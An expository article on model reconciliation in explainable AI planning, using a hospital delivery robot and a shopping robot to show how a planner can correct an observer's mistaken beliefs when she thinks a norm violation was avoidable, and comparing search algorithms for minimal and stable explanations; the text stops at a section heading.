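# Model reconciliation when an observer believes the robot could have avoided violating a norm

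## Why an observer may think a violation was avoidable

Model reconciliation is a way of explaining what a robot or other automated planner has done by finding and correcting the beliefs that make its behaviour seem wrong to an observer. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* for plans that look suboptimal to a human. It can also answer complaints that a robot has violated a norm, a rule that people expect it to follow.

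Sometimes every plan available to a robot violates some norm, and the robot picks the plan that does the least harm. A bystander who thinks the robot had a plan that violated no norm will blame it for not choosing that plan, even though no such plan existed if the robot's information is correct. Identifying what they disagree about requires a description of the robot's options and a way to count violations.

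### Plans and planning models

Automated planning is the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions in advance. It starts from a planning model, which Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write as a list of five things, ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩:

- F is a set of fluents, statements that can be true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is in the pharmacy". A state is the set of fluents that are true at that moment.
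- A is the set of actions the robot can take.
- I is the initial state.
- G is the goal, a list of fluents that must be true at the end. Everything else may turn out either way.
- C gives each action a cost.

An action a has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the fluents it makes true, adds(a), and the fluents it makes false, dels(a). If the preconditions hold in state s, taking the action leads to the state (s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no other plan costs less.

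The five ingredients determine the set of possible plans, and a small change to one of them can change that set a good deal. The 2017 paper gives the example of the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. To carry a block across a room, its optimal plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down. If a person's model of "move" lacks those two preconditions, three actions seem to be enough, and the tucking looks like wasted effort. A person who steered the robot by that model might well tip it over.

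### Norms, weights and priorities

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) represents a norm as a pair ⟨w, φ⟩. The formula φ states what should hold, in a logic with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", and w is a positive number for how much the norm matters. A norm conflict arises when two obligations cannot both be met.

In one example, a simulated vacuum cleaner shares some rooms with a person who makes messes. Its norms are to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not talk to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and not injure people or let them come to harm (40,000). When the robot cannot satisfy all of these norms, it may suspend one for a single time step at a time, with a penalty proportional to that norm's weight.

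Adding up weights means that enough small violations outweigh a large one, which not everyone will like. With the figures above, and ignoring the discount on later steps, suspending the norm against damage for 200 steps carries as much weight as suspending the norm against injury for one. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, prevent this by giving every rule a priority as well as a weight. Rules trade off by weight only against rules of the same priority, so no amount of compliance with lower-priority rules makes up for breaking a higher-priority one.

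In one example, a robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. One rule tells it to leave the shop with everything the person wants, and a higher-priority rule forbids leaving with anything unpaid. For each rule, a plan's violation cost is the number of objects for which the plan breaks that rule. If the robot bought the glasses and stole the watch, the lower-priority rule's cost would fall from one to zero, but the higher-priority rule's cost would rise from zero to one. The robot therefore buys the glasses and leaves without the watch. When the person asks why it didn't buy everything, it answers that this was impossible.

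A plan is violation-free if it reaches the goal and violates no norm. In the shopping robot's model, the initial state includes money for only one item, so no such plan exists. If the only change is that the robot has money for two, it can buy both items and leave without violating a norm. Whether a violation-free plan exists therefore depends on whose model is used. Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the agent knows how its environment works and has acted optimally, so their system never has to consider that the alternative a user asks about might have been better. But a customer who is sure the robot had enough money for both items thinks the alternative was better.

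### A hospital robot and a nurse

In an invented example, a hospital robot has to bring medicine from the pharmacy to a patient by 14:00. The direct route goes through a ward that robots should stay out of during its rest hour, from 13:00 to 14:00. The robot drives through anyway. This is a minor violation, and delivering late would be a more serious one.

Suppose the rest-hour norm has weight 1 and the deadline weight 10 (only their order matters). In the robot's model, it has two plans: cross the ward now, at a violation cost of 1, or wait for the rest hour to end and arrive after 14:00, at a violation cost of 10. The robot considers ordinary costs, such as battery charge, only when choosing between plans with equal violation costs.

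A nurse sees the robot roll past sleeping patients. She does not dispute the goal, the deadline, or the two norms and their weights. But she thinks the robot could have avoided a violation by taking either the service lift or the back corridor. Her model differs from the robot's on four points.

| | Robot's model | Nurse's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lift is out of order | The lift works |
| 2 | The lift needs a badge | The lift needs no badge |
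| 3 | The back corridor is locked | The back corridor is open |
| 4 | The robot carries a badge | The robot carries no badge |

In the nurse's model, either route delivers the medicine on time at a violation cost of zero, but in the robot's model both routes are closed. The four differences between the models don't all contribute to her complaint in the same way. For example, her belief that the robot has no badge doesn't make the lift look usable. It would even rule the lift out, except that she also thinks the lift needs no badge. The robot's model may also be wrong, since a technician may have repaired the lift at noon.

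"The nurse's model" here means what she believes about the robot's situation and abilities. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati write M_h^R for a human's model of the robot and M^H for the model she uses to plan her own actions. If the nurse carries a key to the back corridor, that fact belongs in M^H, because the key gets her through the door but doesn't help the robot. M_h^R describes what she expects of the robot, so it may include plans the robot can't carry out. The robot can't inspect M_h^R directly and has to work from an estimate.

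The nurse's complaint does not depend on how the norms are weighted. A plan that violates no norms has a violation cost of zero whatever the weights, so she can find the robot at fault without having a view on whether rest matters more than punctuality. That question only comes up once both sides agree that the robot had to violate one of the two norms.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Some disagreements are about the facts of the situation. A nurse who used the lift at breakfast may reasonably believe it still works when it is out of order this afternoon. A planning model represents such facts in its initial state. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that stores them in a "world model" of the robot's current surroundings, separate from its general knowledge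 of objects and actions. When a user asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, the answer may be that the world model contains no such cup.

The observer and the robot can also disagree about what an action requires or does. Riding the lift always requires a badge, but the nurse doesn't know about this precondition. An observer may likewise be unaware of an action's effects. For example, when the Fetch robot tucks its arm, it also lowers its torso, which the human in that example doesn't expect.

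In practice, a disagreement about the situation is easy to confuse with a disagreement about the action. Besch and colleagues describe a user who wants to pour from a thermos into a mug, while the robot treats pouring as blocked because, in its world model, it isn't holding the thermos. The user might disagree about whether pouring requires holding the thermos, or about whether the robot is holding it. Both disagreements show up as the same unmet precondition. In the hospital, whether the robot needs a badge and whether it has one are likewise separate beliefs about a single precondition.

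Observers often see options that aren't there because they don't know about all of the robot's requirements. Being unaware of a requirement can only add to the plans that seem possible. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) builds on this by treating the human's model as a simplified copy of the robot's, with some fluents left out. Every plan that works in the full model still works in the simplified one, and so do some that fail in the full model. In the paper's example, rocks prevent a rover from reaching its goal, but it can reach the goal in a model that leaves out the rocks. Real observers also overlook options the robot does have, as the nurse does when she assumes that it has no badge.

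The observer and the robot may also disagree about which norms apply or how much weight each should get. A different nurse might think the patients' rest matters more than a punctual dose. In *WSM-Aware HRI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort mismatches between what people assume and what a robot's world model contains into five types. They list mismatches over social and ethical norms separately from those over perception and over what one can do with an object. Their system checks a person's instruction before the robot acts on it, but they tried it on only ten everyday cases, so the list is more a proposal than a finding. Work on legal and moral reasoning provides a good argument for separating disagreements about norms from the other types.

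In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon considers two people who disagree about income tax. One wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other opposes the increase because they think enterprise deserves its reward. Each can accept that the other has a point and still disagree, because they rank the two values differently. In Bench-Capon's framework, an attack on an argument fails if the audience prefers that argument's value to the attacker's. Factual arguments are not part of this ranking and can defeat any other argument, whatever value it promotes.

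Bench-Capon illustrates this with a diabetic who has lost his insulin and takes some from a pharmacist's house. Someone objects that this puts the pharmacist's other customers at risk. If she has plenty in stock, the objection fails, whatever one thinks about life and property. Bench-Capon adds that the objection still holds if the man had no way of knowing about her stock.

A nurse who puts rest first may accept that the lift is broken and the corridor locked, and still reply that the robot should have waited. Telling her what weights the robot uses would let her predict its choices, but it would give her no more reason to approve of them. Model reconciliation can answer the charge that a violation was avoidable when the charge rests on beliefs about the situation or about actions, but correcting facts can't settle a disagreement over weights.

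Whether a norm applies at all can be closer to a plain fact. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues imagine a woman who orders one taxi for herself and three friends. The booking system refuses because a new city regulation limits taxis to two passengers. She hadn't heard of the regulation, and once told about it she understands the refusal, even if she thinks the regulation is silly.

An observer may also think a violation was avoidable when nobody's model is wrong. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) trace the need for explanation to the user's model and the user's ability to draw conclusions from it. An explanation is unnecessary only when both match the planner's. Suppose a second nurse knows that the lift is broken and the corridor locked, and agrees with the robot's model on everything else. She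 asks why the robot didn't wait until the ward was awake. She knows that the rest hour ends at 14:00 and that the medicine is due by 14:00, but she hasn't realised that waiting would make the medicine late. Her model contains no errors to correct, so a useful explanation would instead follow the plan she has in mind to the point where it misses the deadline.

Some questions rest on a mistake about what the robot did or can do. Kasenberg and colleagues include a person who asks a shopping robot why it didn't buy anything, when it had bought glasses. Besch and colleagues use the term "false divergence" for a similar case, in which a user asks why the robot can't pick up a thermos that it can pick up.

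The wording of a question often doesn't show which of these reasons is behind it. "Why didn't you take the lift?" could come from someone who thinks the lift works, someone who has never heard of badges, or someone who knows all about the lift but hasn't thought it through. All three have the same alternative in mind, which the literature calls the foil.

When the robot's model differs from the nurse's, an explanation based only on the robot's model can be correct at every step and still fail, because the nurse checks it against her own beliefs. The 2017 paper calls this kind of explanation a "soliloquy". If the robot tells her that the ward route had the lowest violation cost of any plan, she will compare it with the lift, which has no violation cost in her model, and conclude that the robot is bad at planning.

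## What an explanation has to change in the observer's model

To convince the nurse, an explanation has to change something in her model. Chakraborti and colleagues formalize this and give a test for whether a set of corrections is enough. The test compares plans by cost, so it can also handle complaints about norms if cost measures how badly a plan violates them.

### The model reconciliation problem

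A model reconciliation problem consists of the robot's model M^R, the observer's model M_h^R, and a plan π\* that is optimal in the robot's model. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M, so C(π\*, M^R) = C\*(M^R). A plan that doesn't work in M, or doesn't reach the goal there, has infinite cost. π\* looks like a mistake to the observer if her model contains a plan with a lower cost, that is, if C(π\*, M_h^R) > C\*(M_h^R).

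To compare the two models, Chakraborti and colleagues break each into a list of statements such as "the initial state includes f", "the goal includes f", "action a has precondition f", "action a makes f true" and "action a costs c". A correction adds one statement to the observer's list or removes one.

In the hospital, the nurse's list contains two statements that the robot's list lacks: in the initial state, the lift works and the back corridor is open. The robot's list contains two that hers lacks: riding the lift requires a badge, and the robot is carrying one in the initial state. Making her model match the robot's would require removing the first two statements and adding the other two.

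The robot may add statements to the nurse's model only if they are in its own model, and remove statements only if they are not. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this restriction, a planner could offer explanations that contradict its own model. The restriction doesn't protect the nurse from false explanations when the robot's own model is wrong.

In the 2017 paper, a set of corrections counts as an explanation if it narrows the gap between C(π\*, M) and C\*(M) in the observer's model. The explanation is complete if it closes the gap, so that π\* is optimal in that model too. For example, the Fetch robot's owner thinks it can carry a block across the room without tucking its arm. If every action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4 in the owner's model and the plan without tucking costs 3, so the gap is 1. Telling the owner that moving requires a tucked arm closes the gap, because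 the three-action plan no longer works. The owner still doesn't know that the torso has to be down, or that tucking lowers it, but the robot's plan makes sense without those facts.

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, drop the weaker version and require every explanation to make the robot's plan optimal in the updated model. The 2024 book by Sreedharan and colleagues keeps that stricter definition.

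Instead of explaining, a robot can sometimes choose a plan that the observer already expects, even if it is less efficient. This doesn't work when the robot can't carry out the expected plan, such as when it involves riding a broken lift.

### Norm violations as costs

Cost in these definitions need not mean time or energy. Sreedharan and colleagues note that another measure of preference between plans could replace it without affecting their algorithms. No published paper seems to have used norm violations as that measure, so what follows applies the published definitions and is not a result from the literature.

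Let n_i(π, M) be the number of times that plan π violates norm i in model M, and let w_i be that norm's weight. The violation cost of the plan is

V(π, M) = Σ_i w_i · n_i(π, M),

and again it is infinite if the plan doesn't reach the goal in M. Write V\*(M) for the lowest violation cost of any plan in M. The robot has chosen a plan with V(π\*, M^R) = V\*(M^R). An observer who thinks it could have avoided a violation disagrees with it about V\*:

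V\*(M^R) > 0, but V\*(M_h^R) = 0.

In the hospital, V\* is 1 in the robot's model, where crossing the ward is the least bad option, and 0 in the nurse's model, where the lift and the corridor are both free.

V depends on the model as well as the plan because the facts determine whether a plan breaks a norm. Zhang and colleagues discuss a robot that gets where it was going but violates a norm by entering a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign. They treat the sign as part of the state of the world. This fits the definition above because someone who hadn't seen the sign would count no violation for the same plan.

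Swapping V for C takes some care because each action in the planning model has a fixed cost, but crossing the ward is a violation only during the rest hour. One fix is to split crossing into two actions. "Cross during the rest hour" costs 1 and is possible only before 14:00, and "cross after the rest hour" costs nothing. Delivering the medicine splits the same way, into a punctual delivery that costs nothing and a late one that costs 10.

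Some norms concern a whole sequence of events, and splitting actions by hand to handle them would soon become unmanageable. In *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020) give each norm a small state machine that tracks whether events so far have satisfied it, broken it or left it undecided. They add each machine's state to the world state, so the planner can determine from the current state alone whether its next action would break a norm.

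Priorities need a further adjustment. A planner can compare plans on the highest-priority norms first and use lower-priority norms only to break ties. Kasenberg and colleagues mention that it could instead give each high-priority norm a weight greater than the sum of all the lower-priority weights. But this sum depends on how many violations are possible, and a shopping robot may not know in advance how many objects the shop contains.

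An action's cost is one of the statements in a model, so formally the robot could "correct" the nurse's weights along with her other beliefs. That wouldn't settle a real disagreement over weights, so the corrections here cover only facts and actions, and both models contain the same norms with the same weights.

The definitions assume that the observer can find the best plan in her model as well as the robot's planner could. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing this by accepting any plan whose cost is within a margin δ of the best. This is risky with violation costs, because a margin greater than 1 would make crossing the ward acceptable even in a model where the lift works, and the nurse's complaint would be dismissed without an answer.

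### Three aims for an explanation

Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish "Why this plan?", which calls for a comparison with every alternative, from "Why not that plan?", which names one foil, π̂. The complaint that a violation was avoidable falls somewhere between the two. The nurse may mention only the lift, but she is complaining that some violation-free plan existed, which could be true even if the lift was broken. She isn't necessarily asking, though, whether the robot's plan was the best of all.

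So there are three things that an explanation might try to achieve. Write M̂ for the observer's model after the corrections.

- Refute the foil. The plan she named either doesn't work in M̂ or violates a norm there: V(π̂, M̂) > 0.
- Rule out every violation-free plan. No plan in M̂ reaches the goal without a violation: V\*(M̂) > 0.
- Show that the robot's choice was the least bad. No plan in M̂ has a lower violation cost than the robot's: V(π\*, M̂) = V\*(M̂).

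Ruling out every violation-free plan refutes the foil if the foil was meant to be violation-free. Showing that the robot's choice was the least bad also rules out every violation-free plan, as long as the observer still counts what the robot did as a violation. If the best plan in her model has a violation cost of 1, none can have a cost of 0. A small change to the hospital example shows that neither implication works in reverse.

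Suppose there is also a shortcut through the staff room, which robots should keep out of (weight 0.5). The robot can't use it because there is a step in the doorway, which the nurse has never noticed. The table gives the violation cost of each plan in her model as the robot corrects her beliefs one by one, with a dash for a plan that doesn't work.

| What the robot has told her | Lift | Corridor | Staff room | Ward | Wait |
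|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| The lift is out of order | – | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| The corridor is locked too | – | – | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| There is a step at the staff room | – | – | – | 1 | 10 |

If she asked "Why didn't you take the lift?", the first correction refutes her foil. But she still believes that the corridor was open and that the robot could have avoided a violation by using it, so she will probably ask about the corridor next. The second correction leaves no violation-free plan in her model, but she can still claim that the robot should have committed a smaller violation by going through the staff room. Crossing the ward becomes the least bad plan in her model only after the third correction.

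The robot's own plan can also look worse to the observer than it was. A variant of the example drops the staff room and adds a norm that robots should keep away from patients in isolation (weight 20). The nurse believes there is such a patient on the ward, but in the robot's model the patient moved out at noon. Crossing the ward therefore has a violation cost of 21 in her model. Once she knows about the lift and the corridor, she agrees that the robot had to violate some norm, but she thinks it should have waited, at a violation cost of 10.

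This variant also shows why the weaker definition from 2017 is of little use for complaints about norms. If the robot tells the nurse only that the patient has moved, the gap in her model shrinks from 21 to 1. That counts as an explanation under the weaker definition, even though she still believes both the lift and the corridor were free.

The robot's aim should depend on the observer's complaint. Weaker aims can take fewer corrections to the observer's model. Here, refuting the lift as an alternative takes one, ruling out every violation-free plan takes two, and showing that crossing the ward was the least bad option takes three. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes model reconciliation in a way that fits all three aims. Model reconciliation requires the two models to agree on some property of the decision, and the original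 algorithm searches until it reaches a model where that property holds. The property is usually optimality, but it could instead be "every plan violates some norm".

Sreedharan and colleagues say that an answer to "Why this plan?" also covers "Why not that plan?", which is true unless the two plans tie. Their condition for a named foil requires the robot's plan to cost strictly less than the foil, but two optimal plans cost the same. If the robot could have crossed either of two resting wards, each at a violation cost of 1, it can show that neither choice was worse, but it can't show from violation costs alone why it disturbed these patients and not the others.

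### Answering "why" questions inside the robot's model

Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz use a planner that already has norms with weights and priorities. Their algorithm answers questions about the planner's behaviour, but it uses only the robot's model. They write norms and questions in linear temporal logic, which can express claims such as "at some point the robot leaves the shop holding the watch" or "the robot never leaves with anything unpaid". The algorithm requires a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome.

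A question has the form "Why ψ?", where ψ is something that was supposedly true of the robot's behaviour. "Why didn't you buy the watch?" becomes "Why is it true that you never bought the watch?". The foil is any course of action that makes ψ false, so it can cover a great many plans at once. The algorithm then goes through up to three steps:

1. It checks the premise. If ψ was not true of what the robot did, the algorithm returns a minimal piece of evidence against it, which is the smallest set of facts, each with its time step, that proves ψ false.
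2. It checks whether the alternative was possible. It makes a new plan with only one objective, to make ψ false, and ignores every norm. If even that plan fails, the algorithm reports that the alternative was impossible.
3. It finds the best version of the alternative. It puts the norms back and adds "make ψ false" as an objective with a higher priority than any of them. The resulting plan is the least bad way of doing what the person asked about. The algorithm lists the norms that this plan violates next to those that the robot actually violated.

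The example is again the shopping robot that can afford the glasses or the watch, but not both. Any of the three steps can produce the final answer, depending on the question.

| Question | Deciding step | Robot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you buy anything? | Checking the premise | It bought the glasses |
| Why didn't you buy everything? | Checking whether it was possible | Buying everything was impossible |
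| Why didn't you leave the store while holding everything? | Comparing norms | It could have, but only by violating more important rules |

The last two questions sound alike but get different kinds of answer. The robot can't buy both items because it doesn't have the money. It could walk out with both by stealing one, which counts as possible because the algorithm applies the rule against stealing only later, when it compares the alternative with what the robot did.

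The person can then ask how the robot would have left with everything, and the robot describes a plan in which it picks up both items, buys the watch and leaves. If the person asks which rules this would have broken, the robot says that it would have left without paying for the glasses. This is slightly odd, because the robot actually bought the glasses. But stealing the glasses and stealing the watch are equally bad under its rules, so the planner can return either plan, and the algorithm doesn't favour the alternative closest to what happened.

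*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) criticizes work by Kasenberg's group for handling only questions of the form "why A?" and for not constructing alternative plans to compare with the original. The first criticism is fair, though a person can describe quite a specific foil through the choice of ψ. The second doesn't fit the 2020 algorithm, whose last step constructs an alternative plan and compares it with the original.

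The planner's speed is a more serious limitation, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms and other factors. In the slides for their conference talk, Kasenberg and colleagues call the planner impractical for anything beyond trivial domains.

### When the answer is only "impossible"

In the shop, buying both items is the only way to satisfy both rules in full. A customer who asks why the robot didn't buy everything is in effect asking why it didn't choose a violation-free plan. The robot replies that such a plan was impossible, without giving a reason. The explanation the algorithm stores for this answer is empty, with no facts, alternative plan or norms.

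Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, saying that reasoning about what in the environment makes the alternative impossible is "conspicuously absent" from their algorithm. One possible extension they mention is working out how the initial state would have to differ for the alternative to succeed. A customer who is sure she handed over enough money for both items would need something like that, because "It was impossible" contradicts her without identifying which of her beliefs is supposed to be wrong.

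The algorithm works for one of the two nurses in the hospital example but not for the other. The first nurse knows the facts but hasn't thought through the consequences, and she asks why the robot didn't wait. The algorithm's answer is that the robot could have waited, but that this would have violated a more important rule. She can ask which rule, and she needs nothing more. The second nurse thinks the lift works and asks why the robot didn't take it. The algorithm's answer is that taking it was impossible, which leaves out the fact she needed, that the lift is out of order.

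Part of the cause is that the algorithm has no model of the listener. Its minimal evidence is designed for someone who understands the norm perfectly but didn't see what the robot did. Kasenberg and colleagues describe their assumptions about the listener's knowledge as hardwired. For future work, they suggest two-way model reconciliation, in which the robot could also revise its norms and its model of the environment through dialogue.

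*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier system that does part of this. A user can give the robot a new rule, remove one, or ask what it would have done under different rules. If the user says "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything", the robot works out that it would simply have left. If the user then says "Make it so", it drops the rule. New rules automatically take priority over old ones, and the paper raises the concern that malicious users might remove moral norms. The user can change only the norms, so a nurse could tell such a robot to ignore the rest hour, but she couldn't tell it that the lift works, nor could it correct her if the lift was broken.

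Later systems have extended parts of this work. In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), the user suggests a change to a plan, the planner finds a plan that includes it, and the system compares the two plans under an ethical principle the user chooses. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) describes a method for identifying the actions that make a plan morally impermissible. Lequen and colleagues (2026) let users describe in temporal logic how they would have liked an agent to behave, then use reinforcement learning to produce a policy that behaves that way.

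Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, use numerical penalties much like the violation costs above. Their program schedules nurses' shifts under twenty policies. Giving a nurse two days off that aren't consecutive adds a penalty of 3 points. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus the number of nurses missing, so a night shift that needs three nurses but has only one adds 7. To explain a decision, the program works out what would have happened otherwise and looks for penalties. This works well for someone who doesn't see what a different choice would have led to, but it offers little to someone who disputes the data, because the program derives those consequences from the scheduler's own rules and data.

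*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) comes closest to explaining why an alternative was impossible. Its method looks for the smallest set of permitted changes to a planning problem that would make possible a plan with some desired property. If the hospital robot's plan had to be on time and violate no norm, the method could return a single change, a working lift, which is more informative than saying only that such a plan was impossible.

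Opening one violation-free route in the robot's model takes one change, but the nurse believes there are two such routes, and the robot has to rule out both to correct her model. The method also has no access to her beliefs, so it might tell her that the corridor is locked when she already knows.

No published system appears to combine weighted norms with a model of the observer and then correct that model until it contains no violation-free plan. With the assistive robot arm of Besch and colleagues, the user and the robot can correct each other about objects and actions, but not about norms.

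Joining the two approaches seems feasible in principle. The robot could search for a violation-free plan in the nurse's model as well as its own. Its own model contains none, but in hers the search would find a plan that uses the lift. By tracing that plan through its own model, the robot can find that it fails because the lift is out of order, and tell her so. It then searches her corrected model, finds a plan that uses the corridor, and tells her that the corridor is locked. This process must end if each round corrects at least one difference between the models, because correcting every difference would make her model the same as the robot's, where no violation-free plan exists. The robot may tell her more than she needs to know, though, because a later correction can make an earlier one unnecessary.

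## Finding the smallest sufficient set of corrections

The robot can avoid telling the nurse more than she needs to know by comparing sets of corrections before it speaks and choosing the smallest sufficient one. Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) define several kinds of sufficient set and give search algorithms for the two that are hard to compute.

### Four kinds of explanation

Let Δ be the set of all corrections, one for each difference between the robot's model and the observer's. For any subset S of Δ, M_h^R + S is the observer's model after the robot makes the corrections in S. In the hospital example, Δ = {1, 2, 3, 4}, with these corrections: (1) the lift is out of order, (2) the lift needs a badge, (3) the back corridor is locked, and (4) the robot carries a badge.

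The 2017 paper defines four types of explanation:

- A plan patch explanation lists every difference that concerns an action in the robot's plan.
- A model patch explanation lists every difference there is, so it is the whole of Δ.
- A minimally complete explanation is a smallest set S for which the robot's plan is optimal in M_h^R + S.
- A minimally monotonic explanation is a smallest set S for which the robot's plan is optimal in M_h^R + T for every T with S ⊆ T ⊆ Δ. However many of the remaining corrections the observer learns later, and in whatever order, the plan still makes sense to her.

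The table lists the properties that Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) assign to each type and shows what each type means in the hospital.

| Type | Complete | Short | Stable | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | No | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Model patch | Yes | No | Yes | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| Minimally complete | Yes | Yes | No | {1, 3} or {2, 3} |
| Minimally monotonic | Yes | Yes | Yes | {1, 3} |

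In the hospital example, the plan patch is empty because the nurse is right about every action the robot took. Her mistakes concern the lift and the corridor, which it didn't use. This will often happen when someone thinks a violation was avoidable, since the dispute is about alternatives the robot didn't take. Contrary to the table, plan patches aren't reliably short either. In one of the 2017 benchmarks, they contained nine or ten of the ten differences.

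The Fetch robot example shows that a complete explanation can fail when the observer learns more. Once the robot's owner knows that moving requires a tucked arm, the robot's plan is optimal in her model. But if she later reads in the manual that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan stops making sense to her, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The paper's stable explanation makes two corrections, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. It leaves out the tucked-arm requirement, so the shortest explanation isn't always part of the stable one. By the same test, "moving requires a tucked arm" and "tucking lowers the torso" would also be a stable pair.

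Counting corrections is a crude way to measure how hard an explanation is to take in, and it assumes that people change only the beliefs they are told to change. It also treats explanations with the same number of corrections as interchangeable. Sreedharan and colleagues mention an earlier study of theirs in which people preferred explanations about the effects of actions to theoretically equivalent ones.

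### Searching from the observer's model

To find a minimally complete explanation, Chakraborti and colleagues search through models in the way that a planner searches through states. Each step makes one correction. They use A*, a standard algorithm for finding cheapest paths, which works as follows here:

1. Put the observer's model in a queue, with no corrections.
2. Take out a model with the fewest corrections.
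3. Run a planner on it. If no plan in this model is better than the robot's, return the corrections that led here and stop.
4. Otherwise, generate every model that is one further correction away, drop those the search has already seen, add the rest to the queue, and go back to step 2.

The first set to pass the test in step 3 must be a smallest one, because the search has already rejected every set with fewer corrections. However, each test requires solving a planning problem to optimality, and n differences produce up to 2ⁿ models to test.

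In the hospital example, there are 16 possible sets of corrections. Crossing the ward becomes the least bad plan in the nurse's model once that model contains no violation-free plan, so a set is sufficient exactly when it leaves no such plan. Eight sets leave out correction 3, and all of them fail because she still thinks the corridor is open. Whether each of the other eight is sufficient depends on what she believes about the lift.

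| Corrections | What she then believes about the lift | Violation-free plan left? |
|---|---|---|
| {3} | It works and needs no badge | Yes |
| {1, 3} | It is out of order | No |
| {2, 3} | It works, but needs a badge the robot lacks | No |
| {3, 4} | It works and needs no badge | Yes |
| {1, 2, 3} | It is out of order | No |
| {1, 3, 4} | It is out of order | No |
| {2, 3, 4} | It works and needs a badge, which the robot has | Yes |
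| {1, 2, 3, 4} | It is out of order | No |

Five sets of corrections remove every violation-free plan, and the two smallest are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The search first tests the nurse's original model and the four models with one correction, all of which still allow a violation-free plan. It then tests pairs and returns either {1, 3} or {2, 3}, whichever it tests first.

The set {2, 3, 4} fails even though {2, 3} succeeds and all three corrections are true in the robot's model. A nurse who has accepted {2, 3} will therefore object again when she learns that the robot carries a badge. This cannot happen with {1, 3}, because every larger set that contains it also passes.

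### Searching from the robot's model

The same search can't find a stable explanation, because stability depends on models the search hasn't reached. For example, {2, 3} passes the test, but that result doesn't show that {2, 3, 4} would fail.

For minimally monotonic explanations, Chakraborti and colleagues therefore start the search from the robot's own model, where its plan is assumed to be optimal. The search adds the observer's mistakes to that model one at a time to find the largest set that the robot can safely leave uncorrected. A set is safe only if the plan stays optimal under it and under every subset of it, so once a set makes the plan suboptimal, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. The explanation corrects every mistake outside the largest safe set.

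In the hospital, the search begins with a nurse who agrees with the robot about everything, and tries each mistake separately:

- If she thinks the lift works (mistake 1), she also knows that it needs a badge and that the robot has one. The lift is then a violation-free route, so this mistake isn't safe.
- If she thinks the lift needs no badge (mistake 2), it makes no difference, because she knows it is out of order.
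- If she thinks the corridor is open (mistake 3), she has a violation-free route again.
- If she thinks the robot has no badge (mistake 4), it makes no difference.

Only mistakes 2 and 4 are safe to leave uncorrected on their own, so there is one pair to test. That pair is also safe, so the robot has to correct 1 and 3. The search tested six of the 16 models. On BlocksWorld problems with ten differences, the same shortcut left between 32 and 128 of 1,024 models to examine. Unlike the search from the observer's model, this one can't stop at the first safe set it finds, because a larger one may exist.

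### True statements that suggest a false reason

Suppose the robot gives the nurse {2, 3}, telling her that the corridor is locked and that the lift needs a badge. She thinks the robot has no badge, so she concludes that it couldn't take the lift, and she is satisfied. Both corrections are true in the robot's model, but her reason for ruling out the lift is false there. The robot has a badge, but the lift is broken.

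As a result, she might order a badge for the robot and expect it to use the lift tomorrow, or she might send a porter with a badge to the broken lift. If she then notices that the robot has a badge, she will still have her original complaint and will also complain that the robot misled her.

The number of corrections gives the robot no reason to prefer {1, 3}, and with a small change to the example, minimising it would even lead the robot to choose the misleading set. Suppose the lift can run on mains or backup power, and both are off while the nurse believes both are on. Telling her that the lift has no power now takes two corrections instead of one, so the honest explanation has three in total. The misleading set, {2, 3}, still has two and is now the only minimally complete explanation.

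Chakraborti and colleagues point out that their search can also penalize some corrections more than others. That wouldn't solve this problem in general, because "The lift needs a badge" would be a good reason if the robot had no badge. It misleads here only in combination with something else the nurse believes.

Requiring stability solves this problem, at least for mistakes the robot knows about. An explanation that relies on a false belief stops working once someone corrects that belief, so it can't be stable. The nurse may still hold other false beliefs, but her acceptance of the plan won't depend on them. In their book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues concede that minimal explanations could count as "lies by omission" to the extent that they rely on the person's false beliefs to stay simple. Many omissions are harmless. For example, a nurse who hears {1, 3}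 doesn't learn that the lift needs a badge, but not knowing this doesn't harm her today.

### The first measurements

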